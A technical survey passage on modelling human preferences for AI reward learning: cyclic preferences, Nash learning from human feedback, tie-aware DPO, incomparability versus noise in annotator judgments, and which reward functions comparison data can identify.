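Unanimity among reward functions can never produce a cycle. If every function scores x above y and y above z, then every function scores x above z, so a cycle would require some function to score a reply above itself. Both interval rules avoid cycles for similar reasons, and a single score avoids them by design.

Majority voting among the functions has no such guarantee, as Condorcet's three judges showed. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give a version of that cycle with scores:

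| Reply | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| y2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| y3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Majorities prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3, and y3 to y1. All three replies have an average score of 5, so averaging ranks them equally. A rule that requires unanimity ranks none of the pairs, because people disagree about each one. The looser interval rule ranks y1, with interval [2, 9], above y2, with interval [1, 8], even though person 2 prefers y2.

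### Comparing pairs without scoring replies

Another option is a pairwise preference model, which takes two replies together and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. For the running example, an accurate one would return 100% for A+ over A, 50% for A over B and 50% for A+ over B. The Bradley-Terry formula cannot produce these three probabilities from a single score per reply, even though they contain no cycle.

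A result of 50% is ambiguous on its own, since the judges might be divided or indifferent. Comparing B with both A and A+ helps distinguish the two, because judges who found A and B equally good would normally prefer A+ to B if they all noticed the improvement. The model can also recover what the groups agree on without any information about the groups. Its two 100% pairs, A+ over A and C over B, are exactly the pairs that all the judges rank the same way. Real judges make mistakes, so a developer would have to accept something like 95% agreement instead, and disagreement from a group smaller than 5% of the judges could then fail to block a ranking.

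Munos and colleagues train a policy on such a model by treating the choice of policy as a game. Two players each pick a policy, and a player's payoff is the probability that people prefer that player's replies to the other's. The goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of P(π preferred to π′).

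In the game for the three-person cycle, sending each reply a third of the time is a Nash equilibrium. Penalizing departures from a starting policy makes the equilibrium unique.

The researchers argue that the method reflects diverse preferences better than maximising a reward. In another of their examples, three types of people have preferences that form a cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the others. The reward-maximising policy always sends the same reply, but switches to a different one if the rarer type becomes slightly more common than the others. The Nash policy gives each of the three replies a probability close to a third in both cases.

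This advantage depends on the cycle. In the running example with equal groups, any mixture of the three undominated replies, A+, C and D, is an equilibrium. If group 1 grows to 55% of the judges, the only equilibrium is to send A+ every time. The Nash policy then never sends C, even though a pairwise model records that 45% of judges prefer it.

Maximizing average reward and winning the most comparisons can require different policies even when Bradley-Terry scores fit perfectly. In a third example from the paper, three replies have scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must send the first reply twice as often as the second. Sending only the first two replies, in that ratio, gives the highest average reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always sending the third. But people prefer the third reply to that mixture 50.5% of the time.

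A model that reads replies in pairs is slow when there are many candidates, and its verdict can depend on which reply comes first. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems by giving each reply a list of numbers that has meaning only in comparison with another reply's list. In the simplest version, reply x gets two numbers, a(x) and b(x), and

P(x preferred to y) = σ(a(x) × b(y) − b(x) × a(y)).

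Swapping the replies reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. The formula is ordinary Bradley-Terry if b is 1 for every reply, but if b varies, the model can represent cycles. For example, if each pair of numbers is drawn as an arrow from the origin, three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120 degrees apart, produce a cycle in which each reply beats the next one with probability 2/3.

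Longer lists contain more pairs of numbers, and the model sums their contributions. The running example needs four numbers per reply, because two can't make A+ beat A and C beat B while every other pair splits evenly. The paper proves that long enough lists can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences. The model also processes each reply only once, so 128 candidates take 128 passes through the language model. A model that reads two replies together would have 8,128 pairs to judge.

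The researchers built four data sets of cyclic preferences from ratings of instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Their model predicted 100% of the preferences in each, and a Bradley-Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. They compare the Bradley-Terry result to random guessing, which is a little unfair. Any ranking of three replies contradicts at least one preference in a three-way cycle, so a model that gives each reply a single score can't predict more than 67% of the preferences. Three of the four Bradley-Terry results came close to that limit. The researchers constructed the cycles themselves, so the test shows that their model can represent cyclic preferences but doesn't measure how often people's preferences cycle.

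On the benchmark RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. The effect on trained policies is harder to judge. After three rounds of training, in all four set-ups, policies that used the new model won more comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo than policies that used Bradley-Terry scores. After correction for reply length, they won fewer in all four. In one set-up, their replies averaged 3,249 tokens, compared with 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry policy.

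Munos and colleagues report that a language model judging summaries preferred their best Nash policy to a standard RLHF policy about 60% of the time, but they say a fair comparison is difficult because the two methods learn from different models.

Later work keeps the pairwise model and changes how the policy uses it. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) turns comparisons into a network of replies with weighted links, which can preserve cycles that a single score loses. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) studies versions of the game with risk-sensitive players. It also points out that the equilibrium with a drift penalty is a quantal response equilibrium, an older idea in which players favour better options without always choosing them. Earlier, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) found that most theoretical research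 still assumed transitive preferences, which simplifies the proofs but rules out cycles that may occur in practice.

### What the gap in a ranking means

A set of reward functions and a pairwise model can both leave A+ and B without a winner. Philosophers disagree about what it means when one thoughtful judge finds no winner either. Chang (2002) describes three usual explanations in *The Possibility of Parity* and adds a fourth.

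Some philosophers explain this as ignorance. In their view, one reply is better or the two are equally good, but the judge can't tell which. If so, each reply has a single true score, and an interval around it can represent uncertainty from limited data. Even then, separate intervals for A and A+ would not show that A+ is certainly better. An ensemble of complete scoring functions would show this, as long as each function scored A+ above A.

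John Broome attributes the gap to vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs. Similarly, "better" might have borderline cases in which it is neither true nor false that A+ is better than B. A set of reward functions suits this view if each function stands for one way of making "better" precise. A reply is then definitely better if all the functions agree that it is, and the case is borderline if they disagree.

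The small-improvement test can't distinguish vagueness from incomparability, as *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out, because a borderline case would produce the same hesitation. Broome argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but his argument relies on his "collapsing principle", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to it. *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also doubts the argument and builds a model that allows both. Allowing both seems right for reward models. A judge who gives one criterion between 40% and 60% of the weight would probably struggle to explain why 39% is excluded, so her set has vague edges, but A and B remain unranked if she moves those edges slightly.

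On the strict view of incomparability, no positive relation, such as "better than" or "as good as", holds between A+ and B. A set of reward functions with a unanimity rule suits this view because it ranks two options only when all the functions agree on their order, and leaves other pairs unranked.

Chang thinks two things can also be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, who were creative in such different ways that neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equally creative either. To argue that they are still comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable to that final sculptor. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect can't make two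 very different artists incomparable if they were comparable before, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

In the running example, if group 1's score for A falls half a point at a time, A goes from (8, 2) to (3, 2). B, at (3, 7), dominates the version of A at (3, 2) but not the one at (3.5, 2), which group 1 still slightly prefers to B. A half-point difference on one function is therefore enough for neither reply to dominate the other. Someone who accepts Chang's principle can't call that incomparability and has to call it something like parity, although the reward functions are the same whichever label is used. Chang admits that her argument resembles the paradox in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else, and she argues separately that vagueness doesn't explain such cases.

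If Chang is right, intervals are the wrong output for these cases, and a list of values is more promising. Padoan (2026), in *On the Possibility of Parity*, takes up the Mozart example and treats values with several dimensions as vectors. Rabinowicz's definition fits a set of reward functions even more closely. He holds that x is better than y if reason requires us to prefer x, and that the two are on a par if we may prefer either. If each function in a set represents one permissible preference, two options are on a par when the functions disagree about which is better. Such a set cannot represent a pair that every permissible attitude leaves unranked, because each function ranks every pair or scores it as a tie.

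These distinctions matter most when the functions represent one judge's criteria. When the functions represent different groups, the gap shows only that the groups disagree.

The table shows how each output, combined with a rule for reading it, handles the tests when the two groups are the same size.

| Output and rule | A+ or A | A+ or B | A+ or C | Needs a common scale | Can cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
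| Single score, average | A+ | A+ | C | Yes | No |
| Single score, Bradley-Terry | A+ | A+ | Tie | No | No |
| Interval, no overlap | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Yes | No |
| Interval, both ends higher | A+ | Unranked | C | Yes | No |
| Set of functions, unanimity | A+ | Unranked | Unranked | No | No |
| Set of functions, majority vote | A+ | Tie | Tie | No | Yes |
| Pairwise preference model | 100% for A+ | 50% each | 50% each | No | Yes |

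## Whether an undecided judge reports noise or a conflict

If a judge's failure to choose between A+ and B is a kind of error, a single score with an allowance for noise is enough. But if she is torn between two aims, a developer who discards her answer loses evidence of the conflict.

### Indecision as noise

Random utility models assume that a person has one fixed utility u(x) for each reply but adds a random error n(x) each time she judges it. She prefers x to y when

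u(x) + n(x) > u(y) + n(y).

If the errors are independent and follow the same Gumbel distribution, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the exact probability of each choice. Benavoli and colleagues list time pressure, limited computing power and difficulty telling similar options apart as sources of such errors. On this account, a judge hesitates when the gap between two options' utilities is small compared with her errors.

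These models pick a winner for every pair, so they have no place for a judge who declines to choose. Two extensions of Bradley-Terry add one. Rao and Kupper (1967) added a threshold for noticing differences, α, much like Luce's:

P(x wins) = σ(r(x) − r(y) − α).

The same formula with x and y swapped gives the probability that y wins, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. Davidson (1970) wanted the odds of x winning rather than y to stay as they are in Bradley-Terry, which the threshold prevents. He made the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. With d for the lead r(x) − r(y), and ν for how readily judges declare ties,

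P(x wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))
P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(x wins).

Suppose we set α and ν so that equally good replies tie half the time. If x leads by two points, Rao and Kupper's model predicts that x wins 71% of the time, ties 25% and loses 4%. Davidson's model predicts 53% wins, 39% ties and 7% losses.

Treating indecision as noise doesn't justify discarding it. Rao and Kupper themselves argued that a model without ties wastes the information in "no preference" answers. Developers often discard such pairs anyway. For example, Meta's Llama 3 team dropped pairs whose two replies were similar in quality.

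*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether ties can be useful. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores a reply by how much training has raised the policy's probability of producing it. Chen and colleagues replaced the Bradley-Terry formula in DPO with each of the two tie models.

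The translation tests used 32 generated translations of each sentence, rated by an automatic quality measure. The best and worst translations formed a "clear" pair, and the two with the closest ratings formed a "tied" pair. Adding the tied pairs made translations worse under ordinary DPO but not under either tie-aware version, whose policies reached similar quality while staying closer to their starting point. Tests on summaries showed the same pattern.

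The tie-aware versions also learned to recognise ties. In one setting, ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of new clear pairs but 33% of new ties. The Rao-Kupper version, trained on both, identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties. However, Chen and colleagues constructed these ties from nearly equal scores rather than collecting them from human judges, so the experiment shows how to use ties between similar replies, not what to do when a judge is torn.

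That difference matters because both tie models make the probability of a tie depend only on the gap between two scores. A+'s average score is half a point higher than those of both A and B. Rao and Kupper's model therefore predicts ties in 48% of judgments for both pairs, and Davidson's predicts 49%. A judge torn between two criteria would hesitate over A+ and B but never over A+ and A. If a developer records her hesitation as a tie, training moves the scores for A+ and B closer together, even though she never said they were close in quality.

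### Indecision as conflict

Aumann doubted that rational preferences must be complete. According to Drago and colleagues, he argued that it violates a person's rationality to force her to decide when she cannot. But a developer still needs a way to distinguish her from someone who finds the two options equally good.

Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or Indecisiveness?*, use choices alone to distinguish indifference from indecision. Suppose a judge may keep every reply she would be content to choose from a menu, and she keeps both A and B. If she finds them equally good, she should treat them alike when either appears beside a third reply. Suppose we then offer each beside A+, a slightly improved version of A, and she drops A but keeps B. She has not treated them alike, which suggests indecision rather than indifference.

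This gives developers a version of the small-improvement test that they could observe. One extra reply is not quite conclusive, because a judge with a single utility and a threshold like Luce's could give the same answers if B were slightly better than A. Reply C settles the matter, because next to C the judge drops B but keeps A, and no interval order fits both sets of answers.

Eliaz and Ok also show that such a judge is consistent, though in a weaker sense than the standard axiom in choice theory requires. Under the standard axiom, if she would accept either A or B from a pair, she can't keep B and drop A on a larger menu. She breaks this axiom when the menu is A, B and A+, because she keeps only B and A+. Under their weaker axiom, she can drop a reply if she keeps another one and never keeps the first when both are on the menu. She satisfies this axiom because she never keeps A when A+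 is on the menu.

The test requires that judges be allowed to choose more than one reply. Most preference data records a single forced choice, which doesn't show whether the judge would also have accepted the other reply.

### How a consistent judge can look noisy

Benavoli and colleagues' Lemma 4 describes what happens when this judge has to choose. She has two utilities, u1 and u2, and combines them as

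w × u1 + (1 − w) × u2.

She means to use the same weight w every time but can't quite manage it. Her weight comes from a beta distribution, a bell-shaped curve between 0 and 1, with mean t and strength s. A higher strength means less variation, and for large s the standard deviation is approximately

τ = √(t(1 − t)/s).

Let g1 and g2 be the leads of reply x over reply y on the two utilities. Her combined lead is w × g1 + (1 − w) × g2, which has an average of t × g1 + (1 − t) × g2. Its standard deviation is τ × |g1 − g2|, because changing the weight matters only to the extent that the two leads differ. Approximating the distribution by a normal curve gives the lemma:

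P(x preferred to y) ≈ Φ((t × g1 + (1 − t) × g2) / (τ × |g1 − g2|)).

Suppose the two columns in the running example are one judge's scores on two criteria, with t = 0.5 and s = 25. Her weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.1.

| Pair | Lead on criterion 1 | Lead on criterion 2 | Average lead | Standard deviation | First reply wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ against A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
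| A+ against D | 3.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 80% |
| A+ against B | 5.5 | −4.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 69% |
| A against B | 5 | −5 | 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| C against B | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 100% |

A+ beats A at any weight, but it beats B only when the first criterion gets more than 45% of the weight, which is half a standard deviation below the mean. A+ leads A, B and D by the same average of half a point, yet it beats them 100%, 69% and 80% of the time, respectively. A model that gives each reply one score and assumes the same amount of noise for every pair must predict the same rate for all three.

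Giving each reply its own amount of noise lets the model fit only some of this judge's choices. We could match the first three rows by assigning no noise to A+ and A, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 to D and 1.0 to B. The judge also prefers A+ to C 18% of the time, which requires a standard deviation of 1.1 for C. But the model would then predict that she prefers C to B only 84% of the time, when she always does.

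Letting the weight vary also gives a random utility model, one in which the errors for different replies are correlated. Both readings therefore treat choices as random, but they differ over whether the randomness comes from separate mistakes about each reply or from shifts between stable criteria.

The lemma proves that a consistent person could look noisy, but it gives no estimate of how many annotators have two utilities or reweigh them this way. It therefore supports a narrower claim than Benavoli and colleagues' conclusion that forced choices leave current alignment methods "flawed from the start". They do note that other ways of resolving a conflict produce similar randomness, and they distinguish this kind of incomparability from the limit of discernment, which can arise with only one utility.

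### What people do when they can wait

Psychologists and economists have studied real indecision by letting people put off a choice. In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) asked people to imagine passing a shop with a one-day sale while they were thinking of buying a CD player. Different groups saw different offers.

| Offers | Buy the Sony | Buy the Aiwa | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
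| A popular Sony at a low price | 66% | – | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a better but dearer Aiwa, also at a low price | 27% | 27% | 46% |
| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its regular price | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Adding a second good offer made people more likely to wait, while adding a poor one made them less likely to. The increase is hard to explain as noise, because in any random utility model a new option can only take choices away from the existing ones. The share who wait should therefore never rise, however the errors are correlated. This argument assumes that waiting is worth the same in each case. A shopper might infer from two bargains that the next shop will have more, although it's not obvious why that would raise the share who wait by 12 points. The choices were also hypothetical.

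Dhar (1997), in *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, found that people deferred more often when the alternatives were close in attractiveness. This result alone could reflect either noise or conflict, because close options are hard to tell apart but also often each have an advantage over the other. Tversky and Shafir's design is more informative because the good Aiwa and the Sony differed clearly in quality and price.

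In *Choice, Deferral, and Consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes and colleagues used real goods instead of imagined purchases. Some participants had to choose from every menu, while others could pay a small cost to defer. When those who could defer did choose, their choices were more consistent overall than those of participants who had to choose. Forcing a choice therefore seems to create some of the inconsistency that a model later treats as error.

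We would expect this improvement from the forced-choice lemma, but a person with one noisy utility could also produce it by deferring on close calls. To favour the conflict reading, an experiment would have to show that people defer more on tradeoffs than on equally close pairs without a tradeoff.

Whether indecision reflects noise or a conflict, giving preference annotators a "can't choose" button may improve the answers they do give, even if the developer never trains on the button presses.

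### Why annotators disagree about AI outputs

The experiments on waiting are about one person's indecision, while studies of AI annotators are mostly about disagreement between people, which can arise even when each person has made up their mind.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They estimate that more than 75% of the disagreements they studied were influenced by factors such as complexity, length or an underspecified prompt. Their full breakdown, in which causes can overlap, is:

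| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

Values in the ordinary sense, such as whether a chatbot should explain how to discipline a pet physically, appear only in the last two rows, and only in MultiPref, while most of the rest is taste. The distinction between values and taste may not matter much for a reward model, since someone who wants a short answer and someone who wants a long one can both be entirely consistent.

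The method probably makes noise look rarer than it is. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs for which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference, and those are the pairs where a noise model predicts most reversals. None of their ten categories covers careless annotation either. "Errors" means mistakes in the replies, so a researcher classifying a disagreement caused by inattention must still look for an explanation in the text. If the replies differ in length, the researcher could easily attribute the disagreement to that.

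The strength of people's disagreements is better evidence of a conflict. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one reply while others significantly preferred the other. Small errors in comparing two nearly equal replies would rarely produce such opposed judgments. Large errors could, but then annotators should also often reverse their own judgments on pairs where one reply is plainly better.

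Zhang and colleagues also used their distributional reward models to identify pairs on which annotators diverged. These models had an AUROC 0.16 higher than standard reward models, where AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair above a random agreed one. The replies themselves therefore help predict which pairs will divide people. This rules out the simplest noise account, in which mistakes fall equally on every pair, though under a more careful version disagreement would also cluster where the replies are close in quality.

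Standard reward models can strongly favour one reply even when annotators call a pair a tie or disagree about it. Skywork-Reward, a Bradley-Terry model with 27 billion parameters, gave its higher-scoring reply an average 84% chance of winning on pairs where MultiPref annotators agreed, and 76% on pairs that most annotators called a tie. Zhang and colleagues found that standard models favoured one reply similarly strongly on divided pairs, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's.

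*Beyond Consensus* groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators. The annotator group includes both preferences and errors, so tracing a disagreement to the annotators doesn't show whether it is noise or a conflict.

### Telling the readings apart

Whether a judgment counts as noise depends on the assumed model. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short paths through a grid, each of which loses two points. The usual model compares only the total reward along each path, so it predicts an even split. But one path consists entirely of good moves toward the goal and the other entirely of bad ones, so most people would presumably prefer the first.

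Knox and colleagues proposed comparing paths by regret, meaning how far each falls short of the best possible decisions. Regret predicted people's choices in a delivery game better than total reward did. A developer who used the usual total-reward model would have treated some of these sensible preferences as errors. The same could happen to the preferences of a judge who uses two criteria if the reward model can represent only one.

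A follow-up experiment suggests a way to test for such criteria. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught all participants the same scoring rules for the delivery game, then showed 39 of them each path's total reward, 43 its regret and 42 neither. Both displays shifted preferences toward the quantity shown, although participants weren't told to use it. People with the same goal therefore gave different answers depending on which criterion they were shown.

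Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded "can't tell" answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether naming a criterion resolves indecision. A developer could find out by asking an undecided judge about the same pair twice more, once for each criterion. A judge torn between frankness and kindness should readily say which reply is franker and which is kinder, while one who sees little difference between the replies should still hesitate.

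Repeating the original question would also help, as long as some pairs have a clear winner. Under the lemma, a judge should reverse herself on A+ and B about as often as its formula predicts, but almost never on A+ and A. Under ordinary noise, pairs with equal average leads should have equal rates of reversal. More time to think, clearer instructions or a second reading should also reduce slips, but a real conflict between criteria may remain after all three.

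These checks require more than one label per pair, but a developer needn't run them on a whole data set. A few hundred undecided pairs would give a rough idea of how many "can't tell" answers to treat as ties and how many as conflicts. Discarding answers makes sense only in the remaining cases, where the judge had nothing to compare, such as when Christiano and colleagues' pendulum had swung off the screen.

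## What comparisons can reveal about intervals and sets

An interval or a set of reward functions is useful only if the judges' answers can determine it. Suppose 60% of judgments prefer reply x to reply y. In the mean-and-variance model of Siththaranjan and colleagues, x's mean score could be 0.36 points higher than y's if each reply's scores have a standard deviation of 1, or 3.6 points higher if the standard deviation is 10. Comparing the same pair repeatedly makes the 60% estimate more precise but cannot show which standard deviation is right.

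Comparing many replies with one another helps a little. Among n replies there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, and the model has 2n − 2 unknowns once we fix its zero point and unit. With four replies there are six of each, so four could be enough to determine the replies' relative spreads. But this works only if every score is an independent draw from a normal distribution, which isn't true when two groups have opposed tastes.

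*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a more general version of the problem, in which judges pay more attention to some pairs than others and may lean towards one answer by habit:

log-odds of choosing x = attention × (r(x) − r(y)) + habit.

A 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.41. Without habits, a reward gap of 0.41 with an attention of 1 fits this win rate, and so does a gap of 4.1 with an attention of 0.1. With habits, any rewards can fit any win rates. The paper concludes that a larger reward model or more labels of the same kind can't resolve this ambiguity.

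### What other kinds of answers add

The win rate also doesn't show whether individual judges are unsure or disagree with each other. In each of the three invented populations below, judges choose x 60% of the time when they have to choose.

| Population | Same answer when asked twice | Would answer "can't choose" |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer x and 40% always prefer y | 100% | 0% |
| Everyone slightly prefers x but makes random errors | 52% | 0% |
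| Everyone is torn and picks x 60% of the time if forced | 52% | 100% |

Repeating the question separates the opposed population from the other two, and a "can't choose" option separates the torn one, so a developer needs both to distinguish all three. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves more generally that, in anonymous data, repeats and abstentions each distinguish populations that look identical in forced choices, and that using both distinguishes more than either alone. The paper doesn't claim that all lasting disagreement reflects values worth respecting, or that every abstention reflects incomparability.

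If we know which annotator gave each answer, we can link their answers on different pairs. We saw that when the two groups in the running example are the same size, their votes could also come from one group that ranks D last and another that ranks it first. Two answers per annotator are enough to tell these cases apart, because anyone who prefers A+ to D also prefers D to C in the real groups, but C to D in the alternative ones.

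Knowing who made each comparison also helps to find a minority with strong feelings, which anonymous comparisons can hide. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer one reply, scoring it 1 and the other 0.5, while the remaining 10% find it offensive and score it −10 and the other 0.5. The offensive reply wins 56% of comparisons, although its average score is −0.1 and the other reply's is 0.5.

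Learning each person's preferences takes many comparisons. *One for All* (2022) assumes that each user prefers the item closer to their ideal point and that all users measure distance the same way. With d features, the shared distance measure has d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, and each user adds d more. For ten features, a single user would have to answer at least 65 comparisons, while 100 users would have to answer at least 1,055 in total, or about 11 each. These counts assume that every answer gives the exact strength of the preference, so users who only pick the item they prefer would have to answer more.

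*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that large preference data sets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per labeler, and suggests recording how long each choice takes. It models a choice as a process that drifts towards one reply and ends when it reaches a boundary, so strong preferences produce quick choices. Under this model, the average reward can be estimated from anonymous choices and their times, but not from the choices alone. A labeler may also be slow because the replies are long, so the estimate depends on how well response time measures strength of preference.

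Rankings of several replies contain more information than pairs. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can fail to identify the separate reward functions in a mixed data set, and uses rankings instead. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) shows how long the rankings should be. If each ranking comes from one of M reward functions, and choices follow the extension of Bradley-Terry to rankings, then rankings of K items identify all M functions (apart from exceptional cases) when

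M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!

where the brackets mean rounding down and the exclamation mark is a factorial. Rankings of six items are enough for two functions, and rankings of eight are enough for six. The condition is sufficient, so shorter rankings might also work.

### Four labels and the loss of convexity

These methods are mostly meant to find differences between people. Drago and colleagues instead ask what we can learn from a single judge who uses several criteria to label each pair of replies "first better", "second better", "equal" or "incomparable". They assume that the probability of each label depends only on the first reply's score minus the second's on each criterion.

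They require four things of any model of such a judge. The most likely label should be "first better" if the first reply is far ahead on every criterion, "second better" if it is far behind on every criterion, "equal" if the replies are level on every criterion, and "incomparable" if one reply is far ahead on some criteria and far behind on the others.

With two or more criteria, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss for every label, where the loss is −log of the label's probability. Suppose all four losses are convex, and consider the line of cases in which the first reply gains on one criterion exactly as much as it loses on another. A convex function that levels off at a finite value in one direction can't rise in that direction, so one that levels off in both directions must be constant.

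"Incomparable" has to be the most likely of the four labels at both ends of the line, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss levels off. Its probability therefore has the same value, p, along the whole line. At the centre, "equal" must be more likely than "incomparable", so p is less than 1/2.

The probability of "equal" must fall to zero at both ends. If it levelled off above zero at one end, it could be no higher at the centre than at that end, where it is below p. This is impossible because the probability at the centre must be above p.

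At each end, the two preference labels then share the remaining probability, 1 − p. Neither can reach p, so each has more than 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses therefore level off in both directions, and their probabilities are constant too. That leaves "equal" with a constant probability of zero, but it should be the most likely label at the centre, so the four losses can't all be convex.

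Without convexity, training may stop at a local minimum, where no small change improves the fit even though a better one exists. Losing convexity matters less for a reward model built on a neural network, since even the Bradley-Terry loss is generally not convex in the network's weights.

### Extending Bradley-Terry to several criteria

Drago and colleagues propose a multi-objective Bradley-Terry model. It gives each label a score and makes the label's probability proportional to exp(score). With d criteria, the scores are:

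- First better: (sum of the leads) / 2.
- Second better: −(sum of the leads) / 2.
- Equal: α.
- Incomparable: γ × √d × (standard deviation of the leads) + β.

Here α and β set how readily the judge uses the last two labels, and γ sets how sensitive she is to conflict. With one criterion and no "incomparable" label, the model reduces to Davidson's tie model. Bianconi's earlier thesis, *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, compared three candidate models that gave up some of the requirements in exchange for guarantees about training.

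For two criteria with leads g1 and g2, the "incomparable" score is γ × |g1 − g2|/√2 + β. The table treats the two columns of the running example as one judge's criteria, with α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5.

| Pair | Leads | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 0.5, 0.5 | 28% | 10% | 46% | 17% |
| A+ and B | 5.5, −4.5 | 4% | 2% | 7% | 87% |
| C and B | 1, 2 | 51% | 3% | 31% | 16% |

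The model predicts "equal" for the first pair and "incomparable" for the second, although A+ has the same total lead in both.

The formula also gives a reason to use single scores. The odds of "first better" against "second better" are exp(sum of the leads) to 1, however much the criteria conflict. If this model is right, a developer who discards every "equal" and "incomparable" label and fits ordinary Bradley-Terry to the rest will still recover the total utility. The developer would need the discarded labels only to learn where the criteria conflict.

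The standard deviation is an imperfect measure of conflict because it is large whenever the leads are unequal, even if one reply is never behind. For example, with four criteria and β = 0, a reply that leads by 10 on the first criterion and is level on the rest dominates, so "better" should be more likely than "incomparable". This requires γ to be below 0.577. If the reply instead leads by 10 on three criteria and trails by 10 on the fourth, "incomparable" should be more likely, which requires γ to be above 0.577. No value of γ satisfies both conditions when there are four or more criteria, but a range of values does when there are two or three.

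### Error that more data do not remove

To analyse learning, Drago and colleagues assume that each utility is a weighted sum of k known features. They measure error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and learned label probabilities. If training finds the best possible fit to N comparisons, then with probability 1 − ε the error is at most of order

R × Λ × d^(3/2) × k × √(log(1/ε)/N),

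where R limits the size of the model's parameters and Λ limits how much the features of two options can differ. The formula leaves out constants and slowly growing factors. Collecting four times as many comparisons halves this limit.

In practice, training may stop at a local minimum. The first term of the limit is then multiplied by γ, and there is a second term of order

γ × R × Λ × √(d × k) × (share of "incomparable" labels).

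The second term doesn't depend on N, so more data of the same kind never removes it. It disappears if the judge never answers "incomparable", because the loss is then convex. "Incomparable" labels show where the criteria conflict, but they also make the model hard to fit.

This is an upper limit, and a particular local minimum could be much better. For two criteria, Drago and colleagues also give a procedure that finds the best fit by solving many convex problems. With a fixed number of features, the number of problems grows polynomially with the number of comparisons, but the procedure probably doesn't suit a language model with thousands of features. They don't know of an efficient procedure for three criteria.

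### Which reward functions the labels determine

A model can predict the labels perfectly and still have the wrong reward functions. The model uses only the sum and the standard deviation of the leads, so any change to the utilities that preserves both (allowing for γ) can't be detected from the data. Drago and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied comparisons, the labels always determine the differences in total utility between options. What else the labels determine depends on the number of criteria.

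With two criteria, the sum and the size of the difference determine the two numbers except for their order. The labels therefore reveal both reward functions, but not which is which or how strong the conflict is, because a judge with mild conflicts and high sensitivity gives the same labels as one with severe conflicts and low sensitivity. Suppose we move each reply's two values halfway towards their average and double γ. Every label keeps its probability, but C changes from (4, 9) to (5.25, 7.75) while D stays at (5, 5), so C now dominates D.

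With three or more criteria, infinitely many sets of reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, because rotating all the utilities around the line on which every criterion is equal leaves every label probability unchanged. For example, the first reply's leads over the second could be (2, −1, −1) or (1, 1, −2). The first reply is better on one criterion in the first case and on two in the second, but the judge gives each label with the same probability in both cases because the leads have the same sum and standard deviation.

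Comparisons reveal only differences between options, so each reward function also has its own unknown constant. This is a much bigger problem for intervals than for sets, because changing a constant alters the intervals but not which options dominate others. Even in this favourable setting, then, comparisons can't determine an interval whose ends come from different criteria. A developer would first have to fix the constants, for example by asking for ratings on a shared scale.

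Comparisons may not determine a single reward function across all topics. *ResponseRank* (2025), which learns from comparisons ranked by strength, notes that Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful only between items or features linked by similar comparisons. If judges compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, a poem's score can't be compared with a recipe's.

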